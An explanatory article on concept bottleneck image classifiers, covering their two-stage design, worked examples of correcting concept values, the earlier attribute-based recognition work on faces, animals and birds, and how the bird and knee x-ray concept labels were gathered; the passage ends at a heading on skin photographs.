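# Concept bottleneck models for image classification: human-labelled visible attributes and their inspection and correction

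## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed set of categories. It first estimates whether certain named visible features, such as a black wing or a hooked beak, are in the picture, and then chooses the label from those estimates alone. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that compute the label directly from pixels, and their intermediate numbers have no names that a person could check. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can inspect the named estimates, correct a wrong one and have the model recompute the label.

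Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They presented the design as a return to an older idea, which other researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009. They tested it on two tasks that later work often reuses. One is classifying 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species, and the other is grading the severity of osteoarthritis in knee x-rays.

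### The two parts

In this literature, a concept is a property of an image that people have named and that the model learns to predict, such as "black wing" or "bone spur". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an image and returns a number from 0 to 1. Zero means the property is absent, one means it is present, and values in between allow for a graded answer.

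The concept predictor, written g, takes the image x and returns one number for each concept. The label predictor, written f, takes that list of numbers and returns the label. The whole model is therefore

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where the hat on ŷ marks a predicted label as opposed to the true one. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is a large image network that returns 112 numbers. The second part is much smaller. It computes one weighted sum of the 112 numbers for each of the 200 species, and the species with the largest sum wins.

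Training such a model requires pictures that people have given both concept labels and a final label. Developers can fit g and f independently, in sequence, or jointly. Once trained, the model needs only the picture as input. Converting an ordinary network takes little work. Koh and colleagues resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and added a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differed from its concept label.

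The bottleneck is the list of numbers between g and f. Since f never receives the image, two photographs with the same concept values must get the same label, however different they look otherwise. A marsh in the background can affect the label only by changing a concept value. If two species agree on every concept in the list, no choice of f can separate them using accurate concept values. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) point out that people can rarely list every concept a task needs, so they expect some loss of accuracy compared with an unrestricted network.

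The bottleneck makes information from the image pass through the concept values to reach the label, but it does not ensure that the number called "red wing patch" carries information about red wing patches and nothing else. Researchers call this problem leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the way developers train these models.

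### A worked example

Take a model with two concepts and two possible labels. The red-winged blackbird has a red patch on its wing. The yellow-headed blackbird has, reasonably enough, a yellow head. Suppose that the label predictor computes this score for red-winged over yellow-headed:

score = 3 × (red wing patch) − 4 × (yellow head) + 0.5

The model predicts red-winged if the score is positive and yellow-headed if it is negative. A clear red patch adds 3 to the score and a clear yellow head subtracts 4. The constant 0.5 makes the score slightly positive when the picture shows neither, so the model then predicts red-winged.

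Suppose the model then receives a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird with its wing in shadow and low sun on its head. The concept predictor returns 0.2 for the red patch and 0.4 for the yellow head. The score is 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model wrongly labels the bird a yellow-headed blackbird. A birdwatcher looks at the two values, sees that the bird has a red patch, and sets the first value to 1. Only f runs again. The score becomes 3 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the label changes to red-winged blackbird.

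A score like this can be any number, positive or negative. The usual way to convert it to a probability is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which maps every score to a number between 0 and 1 and maps zero to one half. A score of −0.5 becomes 0.38 and a score of 1.9 becomes 0.87, so the birdwatcher's one change raised the model's probability for red-winged from 38% to 87%.

The score before conversion is called a logit. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of red-winged divided by the probability of yellow-headed. Here the odds are 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, and the logarithm of 0.61 is about −0.5, the original score. Logits are convenient because the contributions of different attributes can simply be added together. Raising the red-patch value from 0.2 to 1 adds 2.4 to this model's score whatever the value for the head, but the effect on the probability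 depends on the starting score.

| Concept values given to f | Red wing patch | Yellow head | Score (logit) | Probability of red-winged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Red patch corrected | 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Yellow head corrected | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Both corrected | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

Either correction alone would have been enough here. After the birdwatcher corrects the red patch, the value for the yellow head stays at 0.4, even though a bird with a red wing patch is very unlikely to have a yellow head. Park (2026) explains in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard model treats the concepts as independent of each other given the image, so correcting one does not change the others.

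The concept predictor also computes a logit for each concept before turning it into a probability, and designers have to choose what to pass to f. Park calls a model soft if f receives the probabilities, as in the example, and hard if f receives only zeros and ones. This choice can change the label. If 0.2 and 0.4 are rounded to the nearest whole number, both concepts count as absent, so only the constant, 0.5, remains and the model outputs the label red-winged. That is the right species, but the model has reached it without detecting the red patch.

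Other models pass the concept logits to f without converting them. Kůr and colleagues use the term strictly and would not count these as concept bottleneck models, although two of the three versions that Koh and colleagues built for birds work this way. Using logits complicates corrections, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. To let a person mark a concept as "present", the developers have to choose a large finite number to represent it.

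### Networks that predict concepts on the side

Many networks predict concepts without being bottleneck models. A common design trains one network to predict the species on one branch and the concepts on another, using the same internal features. Learning to predict the concepts can improve those features, and Koh and colleagues found that such networks classified about as well as the alternatives. In the blackbird case, the concept branch might return the same 0.2 and 0.4, while the species branch computes its −0.5 directly from the image features. Changing the 0.2 to 1 would leave the score at −0.5, because the network doesn't use the concept values to compute the label. Koh and colleagues gave this as their reason for not pursuing these networks further.

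Probes have a similar limit. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of an already trained network to test whether they can recover a concept from it. Koh and colleagues note that even when a probe recovers "red wing patch" accurately, it is unclear how to alter the network's activity to change only that concept.

Some designers compromise between these networks and the strict bottleneck by giving f the concepts along with other information from the image, which reaches f through a side channel. Corrections then affect the label, but the side channel may carry its own trace of the red patch, which the corrections do not change. Debot and Marra describe the extreme case, a model with one extra unit that already contains the label. Its label predictor can work without using the concepts at all, and the concept values listed beside each prediction would then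 explain nothing about it.

### Reading the concepts and changing them

A concept bottleneck model lets people do two things that an ordinary classifier does not: read the predicted concepts (inspection), and replace some of them and recompute the label (correction). A person might benefit from one and not the other, though papers tend to praise them together. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments around this difference. Some participants saw only the model's label, some saw the label with six concepts, and some could also switch those concepts on and off.

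Inspection allows two checks, which Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Measuring What Matters* with a model for detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. A clinician can check whether the streaks that the model identifies are really there. She can also check whether streaks push the prediction in a medically sensible direction, but only if f is simple enough to read. It is simple enough in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, where every concept has one visible weight for each species. In their knee model, f is a small neural network, so a radiologist could read the ten concept values and still not know how much the bone spurs had affected the prediction.

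A user can also change a concept's value to see how it affects the predicted grade, even when the original value is correct. Koh and colleagues open by asking whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the value for bone spurs were zero. The answer describes the model whether or not the patient has bone spurs. But when the aim is to repair a wrong prediction, the new value needs to be true, and the label predictor f can't check it. If someone set "red wing patch" to 1 for a photograph of a pigeon, f would compute a score as usual.

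Correction in this sense leaves the image unchanged. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish it from editing the image, for instance by digitally darkening faint dots on the skin until the model detects them. An edited image has to pass through g again, which may change other concept values.

Research papers call a correction an "intervention", and Koh and colleagues state explicitly that they mean a change to a value within the model. The term can be misunderstood because in the study of cause and effect, an intervention is a change made to the world. A correction changes the model's description of the picture, and the model then predicts a new label from that description. It doesn't show what would happen if someone altered the thing in the picture.

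Their example is swelling in an arthritic knee. Suppose swelling closely tracks the severity of osteoarthritis but does not cause it. Making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient the disease, but correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of the disease. Similarly, dyeing a red patch onto a yellow-headed blackbird might well fool the classifier, but it would not change the bird's species.

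It is easiest to mistake concepts for causes when a model presents them as reasons. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that bases a lung cancer diagnosis on "smoker" and "cough". Someone who took both for causes might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. To address this, De Felice and colleagues arrange the concepts in a graph of causes and effects. The standard design has no such graph, and its weights reflect only which concepts occur with which labels in the training images.

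### What different kinds of evidence can answer

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) lists three aims for these models. They should predict well, be interpretable to people, and predict better when given the true concept values. Each aim needs its own test. Accuracy benchmarks compare the model's labels with those of an ordinary classifier on images that neither model was trained on. This measures how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, but not whether the concept values mean anything.

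Researchers mostly simulate corrections to test whether they help. A program replaces predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset and counts how many images the model then labels correctly. This measures what a flawless corrector could achieve. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because real people misjudge wing colours.

Whether a concept value measures the attribute it is named after depends on how the model computes it. Researchers investigate this by looking for the parts of the image that change the value, or by checking whether the value carries information about the label that the named concept could not supply. If the "yellow head" value responds to the reeds behind the bird, it will mislead people who read it, even when the model predicts the right species.

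None of this involves a user. Only studies with people can establish whether someone shown a list of concepts notices a wrong one, corrects it and makes a better decision than they would have made alone or with only the label. Much of the evidence of every kind also relies on the same photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers since 2020 that developed concept bottleneck models, and 72 of them used the bird dataset.

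## Why image classification came first

Between 2009 and 2014, computer vision researchers built most of the pieces of a concept bottleneck model while working on pictures of faces, animals and birds. They described the pictures using named properties, which they called attributes. Pictures were a practical place to start because almost anyone can look at a photograph and see whether a wing is black. Researchers could therefore pay strangers a few cents to record an attribute, and could reuse it for many species, including ones those people had never heard of. The studies also ran into limits, several of which recur in concept bottleneck models.

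### Describing faces and objects

*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) used attributes to decide whether two photographs show the same person. This task, called face verification, doesn't involve naming anyone, and nobody in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs. Kumar and colleagues had noticed that existing programs made mistakes people would avoid, such as confusing men with women. Their program compares the two faces on traits people can describe.

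It begins by finding each face, warping it to a standard position and measuring low-level features of regions such as the eyes and mouth. These features include colour values, edge strength and the direction in which brightness changes, none of which describes a person in words.

Next, 65 attribute classifiers each convert the measurements into a score. The eyeglasses classifier, for example, returns a number between −1 and 1, positive if it detects glasses and negative if it does not. Each classifier uses at most six kinds of low-level feature. The training procedure picked them one at a time, always adding the kind that lowered the error most.

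A final classifier then compares the two lists of scores. For each attribute, it receives the absolute difference between the two scores and their product. Eyeglasses scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a difference of 0.1 and a positive product, which suggests the same person. Scores of 0.6 and −0.5 give a difference of 1.1 and a negative product.

The program was right about 83.62% of 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. That cut the error rate of the best earlier method by 23.92%, from about 21.5% to 16.4%. The accuracy of the attribute classifiers ranged from 64.49% for wavy hair to 95.50% for whether the photograph was in colour. Such errors do not always harm verification, because the scores still match if the wavy-hair classifier makes the same mistake about both photographs. But that mistake would mislead someone reading the scores to find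 out what a face looks like.

The final classifier also received six numbers that were not attributes, such as the angle of the head and a measure of image quality, so the model was not a strict bottleneck by the definition in the previous section.

Kumar and colleagues also doubted that words could capture everything that identifies a face. They built a second set of classifiers, called simile classifiers, to measure how closely a region of the face resembled the same region on one of 60 reference people. A simile classifier might detect that a mouth looks like Barack Obama's. These classifiers needed no attribute labels and were about as accurate as the attribute classifiers, at 84.14%. Using both sets raised the accuracy to 85.29%.

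Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, proposed that recognition systems should describe objects instead of only naming them. In their example, a program that has learned only the names "person" and "horse" has no suitable label for a centaur, but a program that predicts attributes can still report its head, torso and legs.

They drew up 64 attributes covering shapes, parts and materials, and collected labels for about 12,000 objects of 20 kinds. They then tested the attribute classifiers on 12 new kinds, including centaurs. Their system could also report what was unusual about a familiar object. When it reported that an expected attribute was missing, such as the wing of an aeroplane, it was right in 68.2% of 752 cases. It was less accurate when reporting unexpected attributes, with 47.3% of 951 reports correct. In one error, it mistook a bicycle's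 handlebars for horns.

Because the attributes are visible, anyone can check a report of them against the picture, although people sometimes disagree about what they see. Farhadi and colleagues agreed with one another on 84.3% of the attribute labels, and paid workers agreed with one another on 84.1%. The two groups agreed with each other on 81.4%.

A more awkward problem was that a classifier could predict the right attribute for the wrong reason. In photographs of cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, wheels nearly always have metal around them, so a "wheel" classifier may learn to detect metal. It will then do well on these vehicles but fail on a wooden carriage. Farhadi and colleagues measured this with correlations, where 0 means that two attributes occur independently and 1 means that they always occur together. The true correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the training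 photographs. In the photographs of new objects it was only 0.17, but the classifiers' predictions for those photographs had a correlation of 0.56.

To reduce the problem, they chose image features that could separate cars with visible wheels from cars without them, then did the same for buses, trains and motorbikes. Both groups in each comparison contain metal, so metal doesn't help to tell them apart. Training the wheel classifier on only the chosen features reduced the correlation to 0.28, much closer to the true value.

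Attributes barely improved ordinary object naming. A classifier that used predicted attributes named 59.4% of objects correctly, against 58.5% for one that used the image features directly. The attribute list was also too short to separate all 20 kinds of object. Even with the attribute values that people had recorded, a simple classifier chose the correct kind only 74% of the time, since a cat and a dog can match on every listed attribute. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each a learned distinction, such as one between cats and dogs based on texture. A strict concept bottleneck model cannot do this, because a person must be able to read every value.

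### Paying for labels

Attribute classifiers need many labelled examples. Kumar and colleagues used at least 1,000 photographs for each attribute, half with it and half without, so 65 attributes required at least 65,000 labels. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to label the photographs.

After looking at a few examples, a worker saw 30 faces at a time and marked the ones with a given attribute. Three workers did every job, and Kumar and colleagues kept a label only if all three agreed. From 6.5 million judgements, they gathered more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000, or under four cents per label. Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, reproduce a similar price from 2008 of $5,000 for 100,000 custom annotations.

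These prices depended on what the workers had to judge. Spotting a moustache takes a second or two and no training, and if three people disagree, the researcher can discard the photograph and pay to have another labelled. The method would have been much harder to apply to a property that only a specialist can see. Even for faces, Kumar and colleagues described labelling as the slowest part of training, because every new attribute needed another thousand examples.

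### Recognising animals without training pictures

Attributes can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because categories share them. In a doctoral presentation, Akata compares the ruby-throated hummingbird with the rufous hummingbird. Both are small, with a dagger-shaped bill and grey on the back, but the first has olive and green underparts and the second has pink ones. A classifier that learns to recognise dagger-shaped bills from one species can detect them on the other.

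In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) asked whether a program could recognise a kind of animal after training only on pictures of other kinds. For this they assembled *Animals with Attributes*, a collection of over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

The attribute values came from psychology research by Osherson and colleagues, who published a table in 1991 showing how strongly people associate each of 85 properties with each of the 50 animals. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the download page at the Austrian research institute ISTA, lists 30,475 photographs. Labelling every photograph separately for all 85 properties would have required about 2.6 million judgements. The table needed only 4,250 values, because all photographs of zebras, for example, use the same row.

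Lampert and colleagues called their main method direct attribute prediction. The program first learns one classifier per attribute from the animals that it does have pictures of. Given a new picture x, each classifier returns a probability that its attribute is present. The program then scores every candidate animal c by multiplying together the probabilities of the attribute values that the table lists for it:

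score(c) = p(a₁ᶜ | x) × p(a₂ᶜ | x) × … × p(a₈₅ᶜ | x).

Here aᵢᶜ is the table's value for attribute i and animal c, reduced to yes or no. The full rule also divides each factor by how common that value is, so a match on a rare attribute counts more.

To see how it works, take only two attributes and three animals that the program has never seen. Suppose that the classifiers give a picture a probability of 0.9 for stripes and 0.2 for paws. Leaving out the division, the scores are:

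| Animal | Stripes | Paws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Tiger | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Polar bear | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The program chooses the zebra, although it learned about stripes from other animals and about zebras from a row in a table. The direct method was right 40.5% of the time on unseen animals. An indirect version, which estimated which familiar animals the picture resembled and then inferred the attributes from those, was right 27.8% of the time.

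Direct attribute prediction is the system from this period closest to a concept bottleneck model, because the picture affects the label only through the attribute probabilities. In the notation f(g(x)), g is the attribute classifiers, and f is the multiplication rule together with the table. The main difference is that Koh and colleagues learn f from labelled pictures, whereas in direct attribute prediction people wrote it down beforehand. The table can therefore include an animal that has no photographs, while a learned f needs examples of every label.

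The method depends less on attributes being visible than the work on faces and birds did. Lampert and colleagues allowed any attribute with a meaning, even geographic information, but a close-up of an animal's head can't confirm where it lives. The shared table also lists stripes for the zebra even when a photograph hides them. This matters little for transferring knowledge between animals, but more for comparing a predicted attribute with the picture.

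In a similar test, Farhadi and colleagues described each new kind of object by a list of attributes such as "furry" and "has snout". Their program then recognised the new kinds with 32.5% accuracy, about as well as if it had learned from eight photographs of each using ordinary image features. When the program learned from photographs using attributes, it needed about 40 per kind to reach the accuracy that ordinary features reached with almost 200.

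### Asking a person about a bird

Bird identification gave researchers a different reason to use attributes. Most people cannot name a pied-billed grebe, but they can see what colour it is. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (Branson, Wah and colleagues, 2010) describes a system built on this. As in the game of twenty questions, the person answers questions about the bird's colours and shapes. The program uses the answers and the image to work out the species.

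Hays's slides include the results for 200 bird species. Computer vision alone identified 19% of the birds, answers alone identified 66%, and the two together identified 69%. When the game continued until the species was identified correctly, adding computer vision reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43.

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, let the program ask people to click on parts of the bird as well as answer questions about its attributes. A click on the beak helps the program locate the other parts and so measure their colours in the right places. Computer vision alone was right 17.3% of the time when given the true positions of the parts, compared with 10.3% when it had to find them. A click took about 3.0 seconds, compared with 7.6 for an attribute question, and adding clicks cut the average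 time per bird from 78.8 seconds to 58.4.

Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, brought the work together in a more capable version. It draws on 312 yes-or-no attributes, which it can group into 29 broader questions such as "what is the wing colour", and on clicks for 15 parts of the bird. After each answer it updates the probability of every species:

p(species | picture, answers) ∝ p(species | picture) × p(answer 1 | species) × p(answer 2 | species) × …

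The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The first factor comes from computer vision. The others allow for mistakes because they measure how often people give that answer for that species, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose computer vision gives a 60% chance that a bird is a yellow-headed blackbird and a 40% chance that it is a red-winged one, and a person then answers that the head isn't yellow. Suppose people give that answer for 95% of red-winged blackbirds and 15% of yellow-headed ones, perhaps because the head is in shadow. Multiplying each species' initial probability by the probability of that answer gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the red-winged blackbird and 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for the yellow-headed one. The chance of a red-winged blackbird therefore rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.09), or about 81%. The yellow-headed blackbird keeps the other 19% because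 the person may be wrong.

The answer frequencies came from Mechanical Turk workers. Each species had few answers, so Branson and colleagues added four imaginary ones, split in the same proportions as the average over all birds. If none of 30 workers called a species' belly red, but 20% of answers for birds in general did, the estimate becomes (4 × 0.2 + 0) / (4 + 30), or about 2%, instead of zero.

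Without that small adjustment, a single zero would rule out a species permanently. Branson and colleagues tested this without any computer vision. If people always gave the answer in the reference table, eight yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any of the 200 species. When the program treated real workers' answers as infallible, its accuracy stalled at around 20%. With the learned frequencies, accuracy kept rising as people answered more questions. All About Birds' *What color is this bird?* describes the same difficulty in Merlin, a bird identification tool then in development, because people see, remember and describe the same species differently.

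For each question, the program calculates how much each possible answer would reduce the uncertainty about the species. It averages these reductions, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and divides the average by the number of seconds people usually take to reply. It then asks the question with the highest result. Identifying a bird this way took 20.53 seconds on average, compared with 32.52 when the program ignored reply times and 42.27 when it chose questions at random. Without computer vision, the average was 76.66 seconds.

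Branson and colleagues got the figure of 20.53 seconds to identify a bird in that experiment by simulating sessions from stored answers and reply times. They assumed that a user would stop as soon as the right species ranked first, and they didn't count the time needed to recognise that it was right.

They also ran a study in which 27 people each used a working version to identify ten birds. The twenty who were new to both birdwatching and the program took 73.7 seconds per bird and chose the right species 54% of the time. Among these novices, those who had tried three practice pictures averaged 52.7 seconds, against 99.6 for those who had tried one, with similar errors.

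Many of the novices' mistakes came at the end, when they compared the photograph with pictures of the leading candidates and chose a similar species, such as the wrong sparrow. Three expert birders using the same program reached 93% accuracy in 31.9 seconds. The attribute questions let novices report what they could see, but they still lacked the experience to confirm the result.

Five people also tried an existing online field guide. They took 219 seconds per bird, and their answers were further from the correct species. Branson and colleagues acknowledge that this sample was small.

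The computer vision in the version that people used was only about 30% accurate on its own, so their answers clearly helped. By the time the paper appeared, Branson and colleagues had raised the accuracy without human answers to 56.5%, slightly higher than novices had achieved with the earlier version.

### Answering a question and correcting a concept

Answering a question about a bird's head and correcting a "yellow head" value both let a person supply a visible fact, but the programs use that fact very differently. In the question-asking experiments of Branson and colleagues, the computer vision component estimated species probabilities directly from the picture. It produced no "yellow head" value that a person could read or replace, and the attribute entered the calculation only when a person answered a question about it.

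The answer then counts as further evidence alongside the picture. In the example above, the reply that the head wasn't yellow multiplied the odds of a red-winged blackbird by 0.95/0.15, or about 6. That factor depends on how reliably people judge yellow heads. If they were often wrong, it would be closer to 1 and the answer would barely change the odds.

A correction replaces the model's estimate, with no allowance for the chance that the person is wrong. In the two-concept model of the previous section, changing "yellow head" from 0.4 to 0 adds 1.6 to the score for red-winged, which multiplies the odds by about 5. The effect is the same whether an ornithologist or a careless novice makes the correction. The other concepts still contribute to the score, so a mistake doesn't eliminate a species, whereas it did in the version with infallible answers.

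The bird program also picks a useful question for the person to answer. With a basic concept bottleneck model, the person has to look through a list of values, notice a wrong one and decide to change it. The good results from twenty questions show that laypeople can supply useful attributes when a program prompts them and allows for their errors, but those results may not hold for corrections.

### The move to end-to-end networks and the return of the bottleneck

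Branson and colleagues had already found that automatic recognition was less accurate when it relied on attributes alone. A classifier that went directly from image features to species reached 53.4% accuracy, while one that had to identify species from predicted attributes reached 43.4%. They suspected that the attribute list was too short to separate similar birds. Using both routes together, as in a model with a side channel, gave the best result, 56.5%.

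Training each attribute classifier separately to detect its own attribute, as Lampert and colleagues had, gave an accuracy of only 28.7%. Training all the classifiers together to identify the species raised this to 43.4%, but it didn't require the "blue back" score to match the colour of the back in a particular photograph, as long as the predicted species was correct. Joint training of a concept bottleneck model has a similar tension, although the developers also penalise errors in the concepts.

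The systems described so far relied on measurements that researchers had designed by hand, such as histograms of colours and edges. Later systems used deep convolutional networks, which learn their own measurements, in many layers, from labelled pictures. In June 2014, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, in *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets*, applied such networks to image patches aligned with the bird's pose and classified 75% of birds correctly. Feris, Lampert and Parikh, in *Introduction to Visual Attributes*, later described these networks as the main tool of computer vision and noted that they had become more accurate than people on standard tests.

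End-to-end networks, which developers train as a single unit from picture to label, weakened the older reasons for using attributes. They needed no attribute labels, and with plenty of photographs there was less to gain from reusing what was learned about one species to recognise another. They could also separate two sparrows without a verbal description of the difference. But they did not produce the list of named values that a person could read in earlier systems.

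Researchers brought attributes back because of that list. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) added a stage that represents the image only in natural language. They reported state-of-the-art results for finding images by their content and very good results for classification. They also tested whether people could understand the representation by having them try to detect the system's failures. The main aim in 2009 had been to recognise more things, but researchers were now asking whether a user could tell when recognition had gone wrong.

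In 2019, Losch, Fritz and Schiele applied their semantic bottleneck networks to segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions. Marcos (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, notes that their bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, but the part of the network after it was too complicated to study easily. A single layer of weights would be easier to read, but then a concept's contribution could not depend on the other concepts. Marcos tried a compromise in which the model gathers attributes into small groups and bases its output on the most important ones.

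Koh and colleagues published their models in the same year. These models used modern networks to predict the concepts and came close to ordinary classifiers in accuracy, whereas Branson and colleagues had lost ten percentage points. Koh and colleagues also measured concept accuracy and label accuracy separately.

*CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces concept bottleneck models back to Kumar and Lampert, and identifies the need for concept labels as the main constraint on the early systems. Koh and colleagues relied on labels that already existed. For birds, they used attributes from a list that Wah, Branson and their colleagues had taken from a field guide website so that a program could ask people questions. Models that learn from pictures paired with text have since removed the need for separate concept labels, because they can estimate whether a phrase fits a picture without them.

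## The concepts used and how people labelled them

A concept predictor learns to reproduce its training labels, including the wrong ones. If a radiologist overlooked a bone spur and recorded none, training penalises the model for detecting it. A concept's meaning in the trained model therefore depends on who labelled the images and how researchers processed the labels afterwards.

The labellers' expertise varies by dataset. Online workers with no special knowledge of birds labelled the images in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the usual bird dataset. Radiologists labelled the knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Dermatologists labelled the skin photographs in *SkinCon* (2023) to help researchers build and debug models for many diseases.

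| | CUB | OAI | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample concepts | Yellow belly, striped wing, cone-shaped beak | Bone spur on the inner thigh bone, narrowed joint space | Plaque, scale |
| Labellers | One crowd worker per label | One radiologist for most signs, two for joint space | Dermatologists |
| A label describes | The species, after a vote | The x-ray | The photograph |
| Concepts recorded | 312 | 18 | 48 |
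| Concepts usually kept | 112 | 10 | 22 |

### From 312 bird attributes to 112

The photographs in CUB came from searches for 200 bird species on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Several Mechanical Turk workers checked each one to filter out unsuitable pictures. Some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, a large collection that developers often use to train a network before adapting it to birds. Caltech warns that such a network may already have been trained on part of the CUB test set.

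The dataset's specification, *CUB 200 2011*, lists 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Most groups cover the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. The dataset has about 3.7 million labels, 312 for each of its 11,788 photographs. The abstract of the accompanying report, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011), mentions that several workers filtered the images and annotations, but Koh and colleagues state that each attribute label came from a single worker.

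Koh and colleagues found the workers' labels noisy. One worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings", even those where the worker had not marked it. Labels shared by all pictures of a species are called class-level labels, while image-level labels describe a single picture.

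Majority voting works well against random mistakes. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so if each worker independently misjudged a feature one time in five, the majority would almost never be wrong. Voting works less well when workers split between similar answers. If 45% chose red for a species' belly and 45% chose rufous, neither colour would have a majority, and the species would be left without a belly colour.

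Koh and colleagues then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) prints the list. It contains no red, orange or green features, presumably because too few species share any one of them. A model trained on these concepts has no concept for the red-winged blackbird's red patch, so it must recognise the species by other features. Because 112 concepts are still a lot to read, Bogani and colleagues limited their participants to six.

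The 3.7 million labels are now reduced to a table of 200 species by 112 concepts, much like the animal table of Lampert and colleagues. As long as no two species have identical rows, the 112 values together identify the species. A test that gives the model the recorded concepts therefore comes close to giving it the species label.

### A bird seen from behind

Suppose CUB has 60 photographs of red-winged blackbirds, and 45 show adult males, which are glossy black. Most workers mark a black back and a black belly, so both attributes win the vote. One of the other 15 photographs shows a brown, streaked female from behind, so her belly is not visible.

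| Concept | In this photograph | Class-level label |
|---|---|---|
| Black back | The back is brown | Present |
| Brown back | The back is brown | Absent |
| Black belly | Out of sight (hers is streaked) | Present |
| Striped breast | Out of sight (hers is streaked) | Absent |

The labels for the back, belly and breast are all wrong, but only the errors for the back are visible in the picture. A young male would cause similar errors because it looks much like a female.

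If a photo shows an adult male from behind, "black belly" is true of the bird, but the belly isn't visible. To predict the label, the concept predictor has to infer the belly's colour from the rest of the bird, perhaps by recognising the species first. The model is supposed to work in the opposite order, predicting the concepts first and then using them to predict the species.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge all of these exceptions and consider the approximation mostly true for CUB. The dataset also records which parts are visible in each photograph. They used that information when simulating corrections, but not in training.

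### Knee x-rays

The Osteoarthritis Initiative followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. Radiologists had given each knee an overall severity grade from 0 to 4 and scored up to 18 signs of the disease.

Koh and colleagues removed eight of the signs, each absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays: cysts at four places in the joint, calcium deposits in the cartilage at two, and worn-away bone at two. The model had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its grades less accurate. The ten that remain are bone spurs and hardened bone at four places each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. A doctor using the model therefore can't tell it that a knee has a cyst.

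Two radiologists graded the severity of every knee. If they disagreed about whether the grade was at least 2, the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, or about whether the knee had changed for better or worse, a third radiologist read the x-ray. If that reading matched neither of the others, the three met to agree on a reading. Two radiologists also scored the joint space. Only one reader scored the eight concepts for bone spurs and hardened bone, so these labels depend on one person's judgement, as the original bird labels do, although this reader was a specialist.

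Apart from joint space, the Initiative scored these signs only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier study in setting the missing scores to zero. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked. A patient with one small spur who never reached grade 2 counts as having no spurs.

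Because this choice gave most knees with grades 0 and 1 the same zeros, the concepts could no longer separate the two grades, so Koh and colleagues merged them into one label for the model to predict.

The OAI labels are image-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different signs. They avoid the problem of the bird seen from behind, because a radiologist scored what was in each x-ray. The exception was that some scores had fractions, such as 1.2, to record a change since an earlier visit. One x-ray can't show such a change, so Koh and colleagues dropped the fractions.

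Knee grading should suit a bottleneck model unusually well because the radiologists who assigned the severity grades used these same signs to decide them, whereas people don't identify a crow by checking 112 attributes.

### Skin photographs

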